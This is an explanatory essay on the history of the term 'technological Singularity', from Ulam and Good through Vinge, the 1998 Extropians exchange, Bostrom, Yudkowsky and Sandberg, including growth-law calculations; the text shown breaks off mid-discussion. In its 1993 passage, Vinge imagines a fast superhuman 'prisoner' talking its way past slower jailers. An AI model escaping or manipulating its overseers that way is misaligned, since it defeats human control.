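# Is the Singularity defined by sudden change or by the limits of human understanding?

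## Where the term came from

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition in human history. Most writers who use the term expect the transition to follow from superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work. They agree less on what would make it a Singularity. Some mean extremely fast change, while others mean change that people could no longer understand or predict, and consider its speed secondary. Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science fiction writer who gave the word its present use, included both ideas in a 1993 essay.

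### Singularities and horizons

Mathematicians call a point singular when a function stops behaving regularly there. The usual first example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. If x is the time left before some date, the curve describes a quantity that grows without limit as the date approaches, so picturing history this way means picturing runaway growth. The V-shaped graph of |x| stays finite near zero but is singular there because its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Vinge (2005) noted in a conference talk that nothing at a singularity has to become infinite.

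Technology does not usually grow like 1/x. Its best-known trends, such as the improvement of computer hardware, are closer to exponential growth, in which the doubling time (the time a quantity takes to double) stays constant. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after ten years and 1,024 times larger after twenty, but it is finite on every date and its curve has no singular point. Growth reaches infinity on a definite date only if the doubling time keeps shrinking fast enough, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

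Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that light cannot leave. The region's boundary is the event horizon, and the singularity is the point inside where, according to the theory, density has no limit. The Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, introduces Vinge's metaphor with the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". An outside observer cannot watch this breakdown, because no signal crosses the horizon outward. Nothing at the horizon has to happen fast, and a black hole can hide its interior for billions of years while staying almost unchanged. As a metaphor, then, the horizon stands for a limit on what can be seen, whatever the speed of change.

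Both ideas appear in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge from about 1995 by Kevin Kelly, executive editor of *Wired*. Kelly described a singularity as "the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite" and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge answered in terms of the limits of understanding, saying the name fits because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

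### Ulam's report of a conversation

The use of "singularity" for technological change goes back at least to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician, who had been his friend for 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation that centred on "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. These made it seem that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity", after which life in its familiar form could not go on.

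Ulam put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but used none in this one, though later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own. He gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men brought up the word "singularity". Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 as Ulam's paraphrase, but also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

Ulam's sentence falls somewhere between the two later definitions. Acceleration drives the process it describes, which fits the definition based on sudden change. The process ends in a break in the human way of life, but Ulam does not claim that people would be unable to understand what follows, and he does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

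"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which complicates the reading a little. The function 1/x grows steadily in size as x approaches zero. Near an essential singularity, however, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any neighbourhood of the point, however small, so its values do not settle toward anything. If Ulam and von Neumann meant the term strictly, their image was closer to failed prediction than to runaway growth. One page later, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics to "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function from a region where its values are known into one where they are not. That method fails at a singularity. But Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and "essential" may be ordinary English here.

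### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that the conversation lacked. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he worked it out in talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

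Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is stricter than superhuman intelligence as defined above, since it covers every intellectual activity rather than most. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

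"Explosion" implies speed, but Good's argument does not include a rate. He does not estimate how long one machine would need to design the next, or how much better the next would be, and whether an explosion happens depends on both. If each generation were 10 per cent more capable than the last but took twice as long to design, intelligence would rise forever, but ever more slowly. If each design instead took half as long as the one before, intelligence would rise ever faster. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is compatible with either case, so his premises do not justify the word "unquestionably".

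Good also touches on the limits of understanding, in a less quoted passage. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be built around vast artificial neural circuitry, and he hoped that his own theory of how the brain works would partly explain its behaviour. Of the later machines, which other machines would design, he wrote: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his account, people could understand the first machine, at least in part, but at some point would no longer understand its successors. He did not develop the remark further. He observed that, outside science fiction, writers seldom made the point about an explosion, and a science fiction writer later took it up.

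### Vinge in 1983

According to his later account in the magazine *Locus*, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The reason he gave there was that once a machine with human-level intelligence existed, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He then published a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

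The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes Vernor Vinge's prediction that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. History will then have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", he writes, and after it "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge had adapted the idea from physics, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. His image merges two parts of the black hole, because strictly speaking the knotted centre is the singularity and the horizon around it blocks the view.

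This first version is almost purely about comprehension. "Soon" refers to when the greater intelligences will arrive and leaves open how fast things will change afterwards. Vinge thought that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers like himself, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

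The other meaning appeared in print only six years later, in a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, which the dictionary also records. A speaker in the story credits the idea to Vinge and explains Singularity as a time when the rate of technological change is so great that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". This explanation no longer includes the greater intelligences. People can't follow events because too much is happening, and they might manage if change were slower.

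### Vinge in 1993

Vinge (1993) set out the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever route came first, he expected two kinds of consequence, and he moves between them from one paragraph to the next.

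| Subject of the passage | On speed | On unknowability |
|---|---|---|
| What greater intelligence brings | Progress becomes "much more rapid" and yields further minds "on a still-shorter time scale" | "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" |
| How people would meet it | "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" | "a great surprise and a greater unknown" |
| Early symptoms | Radical ideas spread in about eighteen months, where they once took decades | Science fiction writers feel "an opaque wall across the future" |
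| The arrival | Probably "faster than any technical revolution seen so far" | For the days or months afterwards, Vinge has "only analogies to point to" |

Vinge states flatly that progress would speed up, but says only that "perhaps" the old rules would disappear "in the blink of an eye". His phrase "exponential runaway" is also imprecise. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the doubling time would shrink if minds built better minds on ever shorter time scales, so the process he describes would be faster than exponential.

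Vinge expects rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the world has to test each variation. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and humans. By this analogy, it would be quicker than humans and would also do things they could not follow.

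Later in the essay, Vinge draws a distinction that separates the two ideas. He calls a mind "weakly superhuman" if it is like a human mind but runs faster. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. One day for the jailers is about 2,700 years of thought for the prisoner, who would surely talk his way out eventually. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though Vinge admits that he can hardly say what it would be like. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever add up to a human insight. In asking this, he assumes that some thoughts are out of reach for a given mind however long it works. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence rests on the weak kind, and argues that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

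Vinge also doesn't settle on one defining feature in the essay. Discussing von Neumann, he writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. Some pages later, he imagines his prediction failing because hardware stops improving, nothing ever wakes up, and the world never sees "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Superhuman intelligence that improved slowly after it arrived would fit the first description but not the second. In the sentence explaining why he chose the name, he mentions only the models that people would have to discard.

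In his 1993 essay, Vinge leaned toward a sudden event. He wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the start, and cited a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. In his 2005 talk, he named two extremes and counted both as ways the Singularity could happen. A soft takeoff is a transition to superhuman intelligence that takes years or longer, and people may never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A hard takeoff is over in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and comes without obvious warning signs.

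Two definitions of the Singularity have developed from these texts. The speed definition requires extremely fast or sudden change, while the comprehension definition requires change that humans cannot understand or predict, whatever its speed.

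## How the definition came into dispute

Vinge's 1993 essay could be read as defining the Singularity by sudden change or by the limits of human understanding, and for some years nobody pressed readers to choose. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, observed that the idea had come up in thousands of conversations, but that these rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. In 1998 he tried to fix this by focusing a discussion on Vinge's own concept. He drew up a list of 34 people, including himself, and asked for comments. Thirteen people wrote comments, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, where a small movement debated how technology might overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other human constraints.

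Hanson's list included I. J. Good, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but none of them commented. The commenters included science fiction writers, philosophers, a quantum theorist and Hanson himself. Their comments are good evidence of how people interested in the Singularity used the word, but much weaker evidence of what scientists in general thought about it.

### Three claims under one name

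The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most careful attempt to sort out the word. Different authors meant different things by it, he noted, and sometimes one author meant different things on different occasions. He separated three claims:

- Verticality: at some point in time, technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
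- Unpredictability, or the "prediction horizon": beyond some point in time people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence turned out to be true and Unpredictability false, Bostrom asked, would there have been no Singularity, or a Singularity whose nature Vinge had misjudged?

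The same puzzle arises with swans. Whether a black bird of the same shape is a swan depends on whether being white is part of what "swan" means or just something Europeans wrongly believed about all swans. Bostrom called his own puzzle a "purely verbal question", and he was right that no observation could settle it. But he wanted to prevent arguments in which two people expect the same events and still disagree about whether the Singularity is coming.

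A different test case removes Verticality, so that superhuman minds exist and nobody can foresee what they will do, but change comes at a moderate pace. Bostrom did not ask about this case, though Damien Sullivan, another commenter, came close to it. His post was one of fifteen by Hal Finney (1998), Hanson, Vinge and five others that the editors picked from the email discussion. Sullivan took the Singularity at its most basic level to be the point where a science fiction writer can no longer imagine stories. He wrote that human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities would qualify, even while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

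Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on artificial intelligence, separated the two ideas for a different purpose, to persuade doubters that the Singularity would be fast. In a post to the list, he asked whether they would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would look to people of 1998 as if it had gone through a Singularity, "Just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". He argued that anyone who said yes already believed a Singularity was possible and was only insisting that it happen at a comfortable pace. The argument works only if incomprehensible change counts as a Singularity even when it takes a million years, though Yudkowsky expected the actual Singularity to be very quick.

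Bostrom gives the three claims equal weight in his list, but he relies on speed to judge particular cases. By nanotechnology he meant machines that could assemble nearly anything molecule by molecule. If it came without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the day but no Singularity, because the design problems would be huge and several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. If superintelligence came without nanotechnology, he thought there might still be a Singularity, because important features of the world could become radically different in a very short time. Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not bring a Singularity, but he argued that without greater minds to handle them, tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

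Bostrom doubted the claim of Unpredictability, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it a defining feature of the Singularity, because doing so created a mental block against thinking about what would come afterwards. Hanson also used the phrase "mental block" in his comment, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who invoked the unknowable to stop other people's analysis.

Other commenters divided the concept differently. Hanson found two essential claims in it: that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster, and that humans would understand their successors as poorly as goldfish understand humans. Max More, a philosopher and a leader of the Extropian movement, identified two assumptions, both mainly about speed: that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and that everything would then change within weeks at most. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who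 had read the same essay as More, listed three hypotheses that did not include a rate of change: that AI would come to dominate every area where human superiority had mattered, that nobody could make predictions beyond that point, and that new technology would enable whatever physics allows, which would make prediction pointless.

### Vinge's restatement and Hanson's complaint

Vinge opened his reply by saying that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would then yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He repeated both points when he answered Broderick and again on the email list. He told Broderick that his notion of the Singularity came down to these two points.

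Neither point concerns how fast things would change once superhuman intelligence existed. Vinge told Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, which he inferred mostly by analogy with past progress. In a part of the reply that Finney quoted on the list, Vinge explained that people were building devices that could run simulations faster than their own brains could. He thought it plausible that the resulting speed-up would look like Verticality compared with the human phase of history. This comparison doesn't require either rate of change to be infinite.

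Vinge also denied that his Singularity implied anything infinite, as he would again in 2005. He told Peter McCluskey, another commenter, that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He had wanted the metaphor to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

In this restatement, Vinge comes closer to the comprehension definition than he did in his 1993 essay, but in a weaker form than the one Bostrom had criticised. Under Unpredictability, people can predict nothing beyond physics, whereas "less understandable" is a matter of degree and a great deal could remain understandable. Vinge noted that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while these commenters mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He called the mild form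 of that claim still very credible and admitted that his intuition favoured the strong form.

However, the restatement does not quite answer Bostrom's question. Vinge's second point is a prediction about what superhuman intelligence would bring. If such minds arrived and people easily understood everything they did, the prediction would be false, but Vinge does not say whether a Singularity would still have happened. He says only that incomprehension is part of his notion, which suggests that it would not have.

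Hanson had hoped for something he could test, and he was disappointed. On 11 September he had already complained on the list that "many prefer to talk about their own concept". To keep the discussion on Vinge's concept, he had declined to answer Bostrom's analysis of uploads, human minds copied into computers, because he believed that Vinge had disavowed it. On 16 September Vinge wrote that he had not ruled uploads out. He repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the world after humans entirely open. About half an hour after forwarding this message, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." By "singularity", he wrote, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would follow, but that they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend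 them.

The complaint is partly fair. An economist can compare a predicted growth rate with past rates, as Hanson had done in his own comment, but Vinge's two points contain no growth rate. By moving speed out of the definition, Vinge made his concept easier to defend and harder to test. But Hanson's summary is too broad. "Big changes" would also describe the spread of railways, while Vinge had claimed a particular kind of change, one that people would understand less well than earlier progress. Vinge's first point also includes a rough date, "another few years" of progress.

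Vinge still expected rapid change. In the same message he sorted the possible futures into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and he rated a very hard takeoff the most likely. A reader could easily mistake that forecast for part of the definition. When Extropy Online, the movement's web magazine, published the exchange, it asked in its announcement whether the world's development would reach infinite speed around 2030 or "just" speed up beyond human comprehension. Both options involve a speed-up, and Vinge had explicitly rejected the infinite one.

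The selection of posts ends with a joke that more clearly separates the limits of human understanding from the pace of change. Mitchell Porter, one of the thirteen, reported that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. His results were that superintelligences would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans and that change would go on accelerating forever.

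### Definitions by profession

On 18 September, Yudkowsky offered an explanation for the disagreement in a parody of the King James Bible. He wrote that each man came to know the Singularity according to his profession and described it "with the words he loved". In the parody, Vinge the mathematician called it self-referential and therefore unknowable, and said that it broke existing models. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnologist, promised complete control over matter and, because he worked with nanoseconds, spoke of high-speed intelligence. Hanson the economist found it unlike all the laws of economics he knew and concluded that it would proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like other revolutions. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who loved intelligence and so exalted the Singularity above all other things. He concluded that many knew it according to their own prejudices,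 but that "the whole truth was known to none".

The comments support much of this. Hanson wanted to know how faster processors would affect the growth rate of the world economy. Nielsen argued that people could already predict something about superhuman machines by working out what relativity, quantum mechanics and the theory of computation rule out. Bostrom, the philosopher, asked which claims belonged to the definition. More remarked that the idea of superintelligence transforming the world overnight comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist.

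Professional training also affects which definition a person finds usable. Economists can measure speed but not incomprehension, so those who take up the Singularity tend to turn it into a claim about growth. A novelist who has to describe the year 2100 runs into the limits of understanding long before needing a growth statistic. Profession is not a complete explanation, however, since Vinge was a mathematician but did not insist on the literal sense of "singularity" and repeatedly denied that anything would become infinite.

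Several participants wanted a different word, and their proposals reflect the same disagreement. Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, preferred "the Spike", because technology's exponential curve looks like a spike on a graph. The image suggests speed, but Broderick explained that Vinge meant "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", which concerns foresight. More expected a Surge, an acceleration without a sudden break. McCluskey worried that the mathematical word encouraged apocalyptic expectations and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension", which refer to passing beyond the human condition without specifying how quickly. Vinge liked "the transcendence" because nobody would read infinity into it, though he thought its religious associations were a weakness.

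Two proposals used the image of a horizon. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commenters, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon belongs to an observer, so different people could reach theirs at different times. Michael Lorrey argued on the list that people would become more intelligent as they approached the Singularity and would see further ahead, so it would always lie in the future.

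Vinge conceded on 19 September that a person who became greater than human would rightly see a horizon. He kept "singularity" for two reasons. Human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also implies that the same person approaches and crosses it. He compared the change to a four-celled embryo growing into a child, which could technically be called enhancing the embryo, though it would be strange to say the embryo had moved on to better things. He mentioned speed only in passing, writing that the persistence of identity becomes a problem when change is "large enough or fast enough".

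### Yudkowsky's three schools

None of the new names displaced the old one. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2007 with *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He was tired of seeing distinct ideas mashed into what he called "Singularity paste". He identified three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

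| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
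| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than humans can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and progress surges to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

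The core claims of the three views are compatible and support one another. If technological change accelerates, it may soon improve on human intelligence. If better minds then design better minds, change accelerates further, and the resulting world is likely to be stranger than one that people built unaided.

The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky imagines a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict anything that late. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress would outpace the old curve once machines did the research at the speed of transistors. These two claims conflict with each other as well, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who predicts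 that superhuman minds will improve rapidly until they meet physical limits is describing a period that, under the strong Event Horizon claim, nobody can predict.

The Event Horizon school corresponds fairly closely to the comprehension definition, but no single school corresponds to the speed definition. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, and others in the Accelerating Change school expect change to become very fast, but along a smooth curve that a careful forecaster could have drawn in advance. Yudkowsky and others in the Intelligence Explosion school expect a break from that curve. People who agree that the Singularity is about speed can therefore still disagree about whether the change will be sudden and whether anyone will foresee it.

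Yudkowsky's schools also differ from Bostrom's claims because they are arguments, whereas Bostrom listed outcomes: fast progress, a superhuman mind, and a failure of prediction. Yudkowsky did not count a definition as a school unless it had separate premises and conclusions. His counterexample was an old Extropian document that defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it.

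Yudkowsky also said that the Event Horizon thesis was the original meaning of the term, since Vinge had coined the word. Vinge's 1983 article supports his claim about the meaning, but the word is older, as Vinge had acknowledged to the commenters in 1998. The earliest meaning is not necessarily the correct one, because many words have changed meaning since they were first used.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

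Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had been sorting the term's meanings since before the 1998 exchange. Broderick reported that Sandberg then had three: the Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable; the Inflexion Point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow; and the Wall or Prediction Horizon, after which things become too strange to predict or understand. Unlike Bostrom's list, which also had three meanings, Sandberg's included a slowdown but had no separate entry for superhuman intelligence.

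In 2010, Sandberg wrote in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the concept had acquired an "unfortunately large number of meanings" and listed nine, three times as many as in the earlier list.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents he names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, along with linked economic growth and social change | Kurzweil, Smart |
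| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
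| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans succeed humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes from acceleration to deceleration | The Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

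Only one of the nine meanings, the prediction horizon, is directly about human understanding, and even that one combines two causes. Events might move too quickly for anyone to follow, or a superhuman mind might do things that people could not predict at any pace. Most of the other meanings concern growth, and Sandberg devoted the rest of his paper to them. The paper was about models, so it naturally focused on ideas that can be written as equations. The number of growth meanings therefore shows how much formal work people had done on speed, but not that most people who used the word meant speed.

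Sandberg also treated speed as separate from whatever else writers mean by a Singularity. Any kind of Singularity can be fast or slow, taking place on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. It can also be local, when one system or small group pulls ahead, or global, when the whole economy changes. This scheme allows for a slow Singularity, which would be a contradiction under the speed definition.

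One of Sandberg's models shows that superhuman intelligence can emerge without accelerating progress, so an event can fit one meaning of "Singularity" and not another. In this "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If humans score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the machines pass humans after 45 years. People might still experience this as a sudden jump. Sandberg suggests that humans notice differences in intelligence near their own level much better than differences far below it, so the machines would seem to make no progress for decades and then quickly overtake them. An observer who relied on surprise would report a Singularity in the speed sense, even though the machines had improved at a constant rate.

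Sandberg saw three major groupings among the nine definitions: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noting them first, but they match Bostrom's only loosely. Bostrom's Verticality is a moment of extremely fast development, whereas accelerating change can go on for centuries without such a moment.

By then some critics wanted to avoid the term. Sandberg also complained that the word had led people to assume it meant a literal mathematical singularity and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge had tried to prevent the same misunderstanding twelve years earlier.

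In *Superintelligence*, a book about the prospect and dangers of machine minds, Bostrom (2014) abandoned the term "singularity". He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had gathered an aura of techno-utopian, almost religious expectation. Since most of its meanings had nothing to do with his argument, he chose more precise terms, chiefly "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence". "Machine superintelligence" is one of his three claims from 1998, and it implies nothing about pace or about what people could predict. But Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests a runaway process, so anyone discussing superhuman minds that arrive and improve over several decades needs another term.

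## Defining the Singularity by speed

A claim that change will become "extremely fast" is too vague to check. A definition based on speed has to specify what is growing, such as machine intelligence, computing power or world economic output. It also has to specify how to measure the rate of growth and how fast the growth must be to count as a Singularity. Bostrom's "Verticality" definition specifies none of these.

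In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a fuller definition from Ammon Eden and colleagues, in which the growth of some quantity will accelerate and the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. For Thorstad, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He bases the required size of the discontinuity on what proponents expect. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require machines at least 100 to 1,000 times more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

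These thresholds specify how far the growth goes, and a machine could reach them in a week or in a thousand years. Requiring the growth to accelerate narrows this range less than it seems to.

### Three growth laws

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and at first grows by 3 per cent a year. How x grows after that depends on how its growth changes with its size. In the formulas below, dx/dt is the amount x gains per year and t is the number of years since the start.

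- Exponential growth: dx/dt = 0.03x. The gain is always 3 per cent of x, so x = e^(0.03t). Each doubling takes 23.1 years.
- Hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = 0.03x². The growth rate rises in step with x, from 3 per cent when x is 1 to 6 per cent when x is 2. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.03t), which becomes infinite after 33.3 years. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2.
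- Slowing growth: dx/dt = 0.03√x. The growth rate falls as x rises, and x = (1 + 0.015t)². The first doubling takes 27.6 years and the second 39.1.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.10 |
| 33.3 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.25 |

After ten years, the largest of the three values is only 8 per cent above the smallest. An observer with rough data could not tell which law the values followed, even though one of the laws reaches infinity within the next 25 years.

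The second law would give the Singularity an exact date, when x becomes infinite, but reaching infinity is not the same as changing suddenly. If the exponent in the law were 1.01 instead of 2, x would still become infinite, but only after some 3,300 years. An exponential process that doubled every day would never become infinite, though people would certainly call it sudden. The growth rate can even keep rising forever without x becoming infinite on any date. If the rate starts at 3 per cent and doubles every twenty years, it reaches 96 per cent after a century, and x is still finite.

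Thorstad points out that exponential growth is "accelerating" only in absolute terms. The quantity gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have therefore assumed growth that is faster than exponential. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad reports it, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

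### Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky derived growth of this kind from ordinary progress in computer hardware. Hanson quoted this argument in the September posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) and called it the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth.

Human engineers, the argument begins, double the speed of computers every two years. On that trend Yudkowsky expected computers to match human minds in about 2035. Suppose that computers then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years, like the ones before it. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total is

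2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the hyperbolic law, so each one covers half of the time left before the series ends. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times faster and the end is about a day and a half away, and after twenty doublings the end is two minutes away.

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thought and that nothing except thinking takes time. If every doubling also needed three months to build and test the new machines, and faster thought could not shorten those months, the doublings would take 27 months, 15, 9, 6 and so on, approaching three. Computers would still go through 24 doublings in the first ten years, making them almost 17 million times faster, but growth would become roughly exponential and their speed would never reach infinity.

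Hanson disputed the first assumption. He took Yudkowsky to mean that hardware improves in proportion to the computing power behind it, but was unsure whether this meant the brains and computers of all humanity or only those doing hardware research. If it meant all humanity, the claim conflicted with history, because the human population had grown for a very long time without any improvement in computers, and had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time. If it meant hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson did not think anyone would expect that.

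He asked the list whether anybody had figures on this, and economists have since produced some. According to a review that Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling time in Moore's Law stayed about the same only because the industry used vastly more labour and capital. This is strong evidence against the model as Hanson read it, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's own example, which concerns faster researchers. Eighteen people working in parallel may duplicate one another's work in a way that one person thinking eighteen times as fast would not.

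Damien Sullivan objected that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback Yudkowsky described was not new and had so far produced steady exponential growth. He could see computers doing more of the work as the next step. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why."

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he had meant the passage as an "introduction/illustration" of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming machines with exactly human abilities. He still thought the passage understated the case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after a machine surpassed human abilities, based on what he called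 an "amateur's grasp" of how fast such a machine could build things. He had given up the claim that the doublings would reach infinity by a particular date. He still expected the change to be fast, but he no longer had the series of doublings to calculate how fast.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that set "doomsday" for Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for the past two thousand years. The day has now passed, and Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, asked two scholars why the prediction had failed.

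The formula for the world's population N in year t is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

In most species, crowding eventually slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that humans might be different because people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might improve its own living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population. This gives almost exactly the hyperbolic law, in which each doubling takes about half the time left before the date when the curve reaches infinity. They fitted the curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, and it typically missed them by only about 7 per cent.

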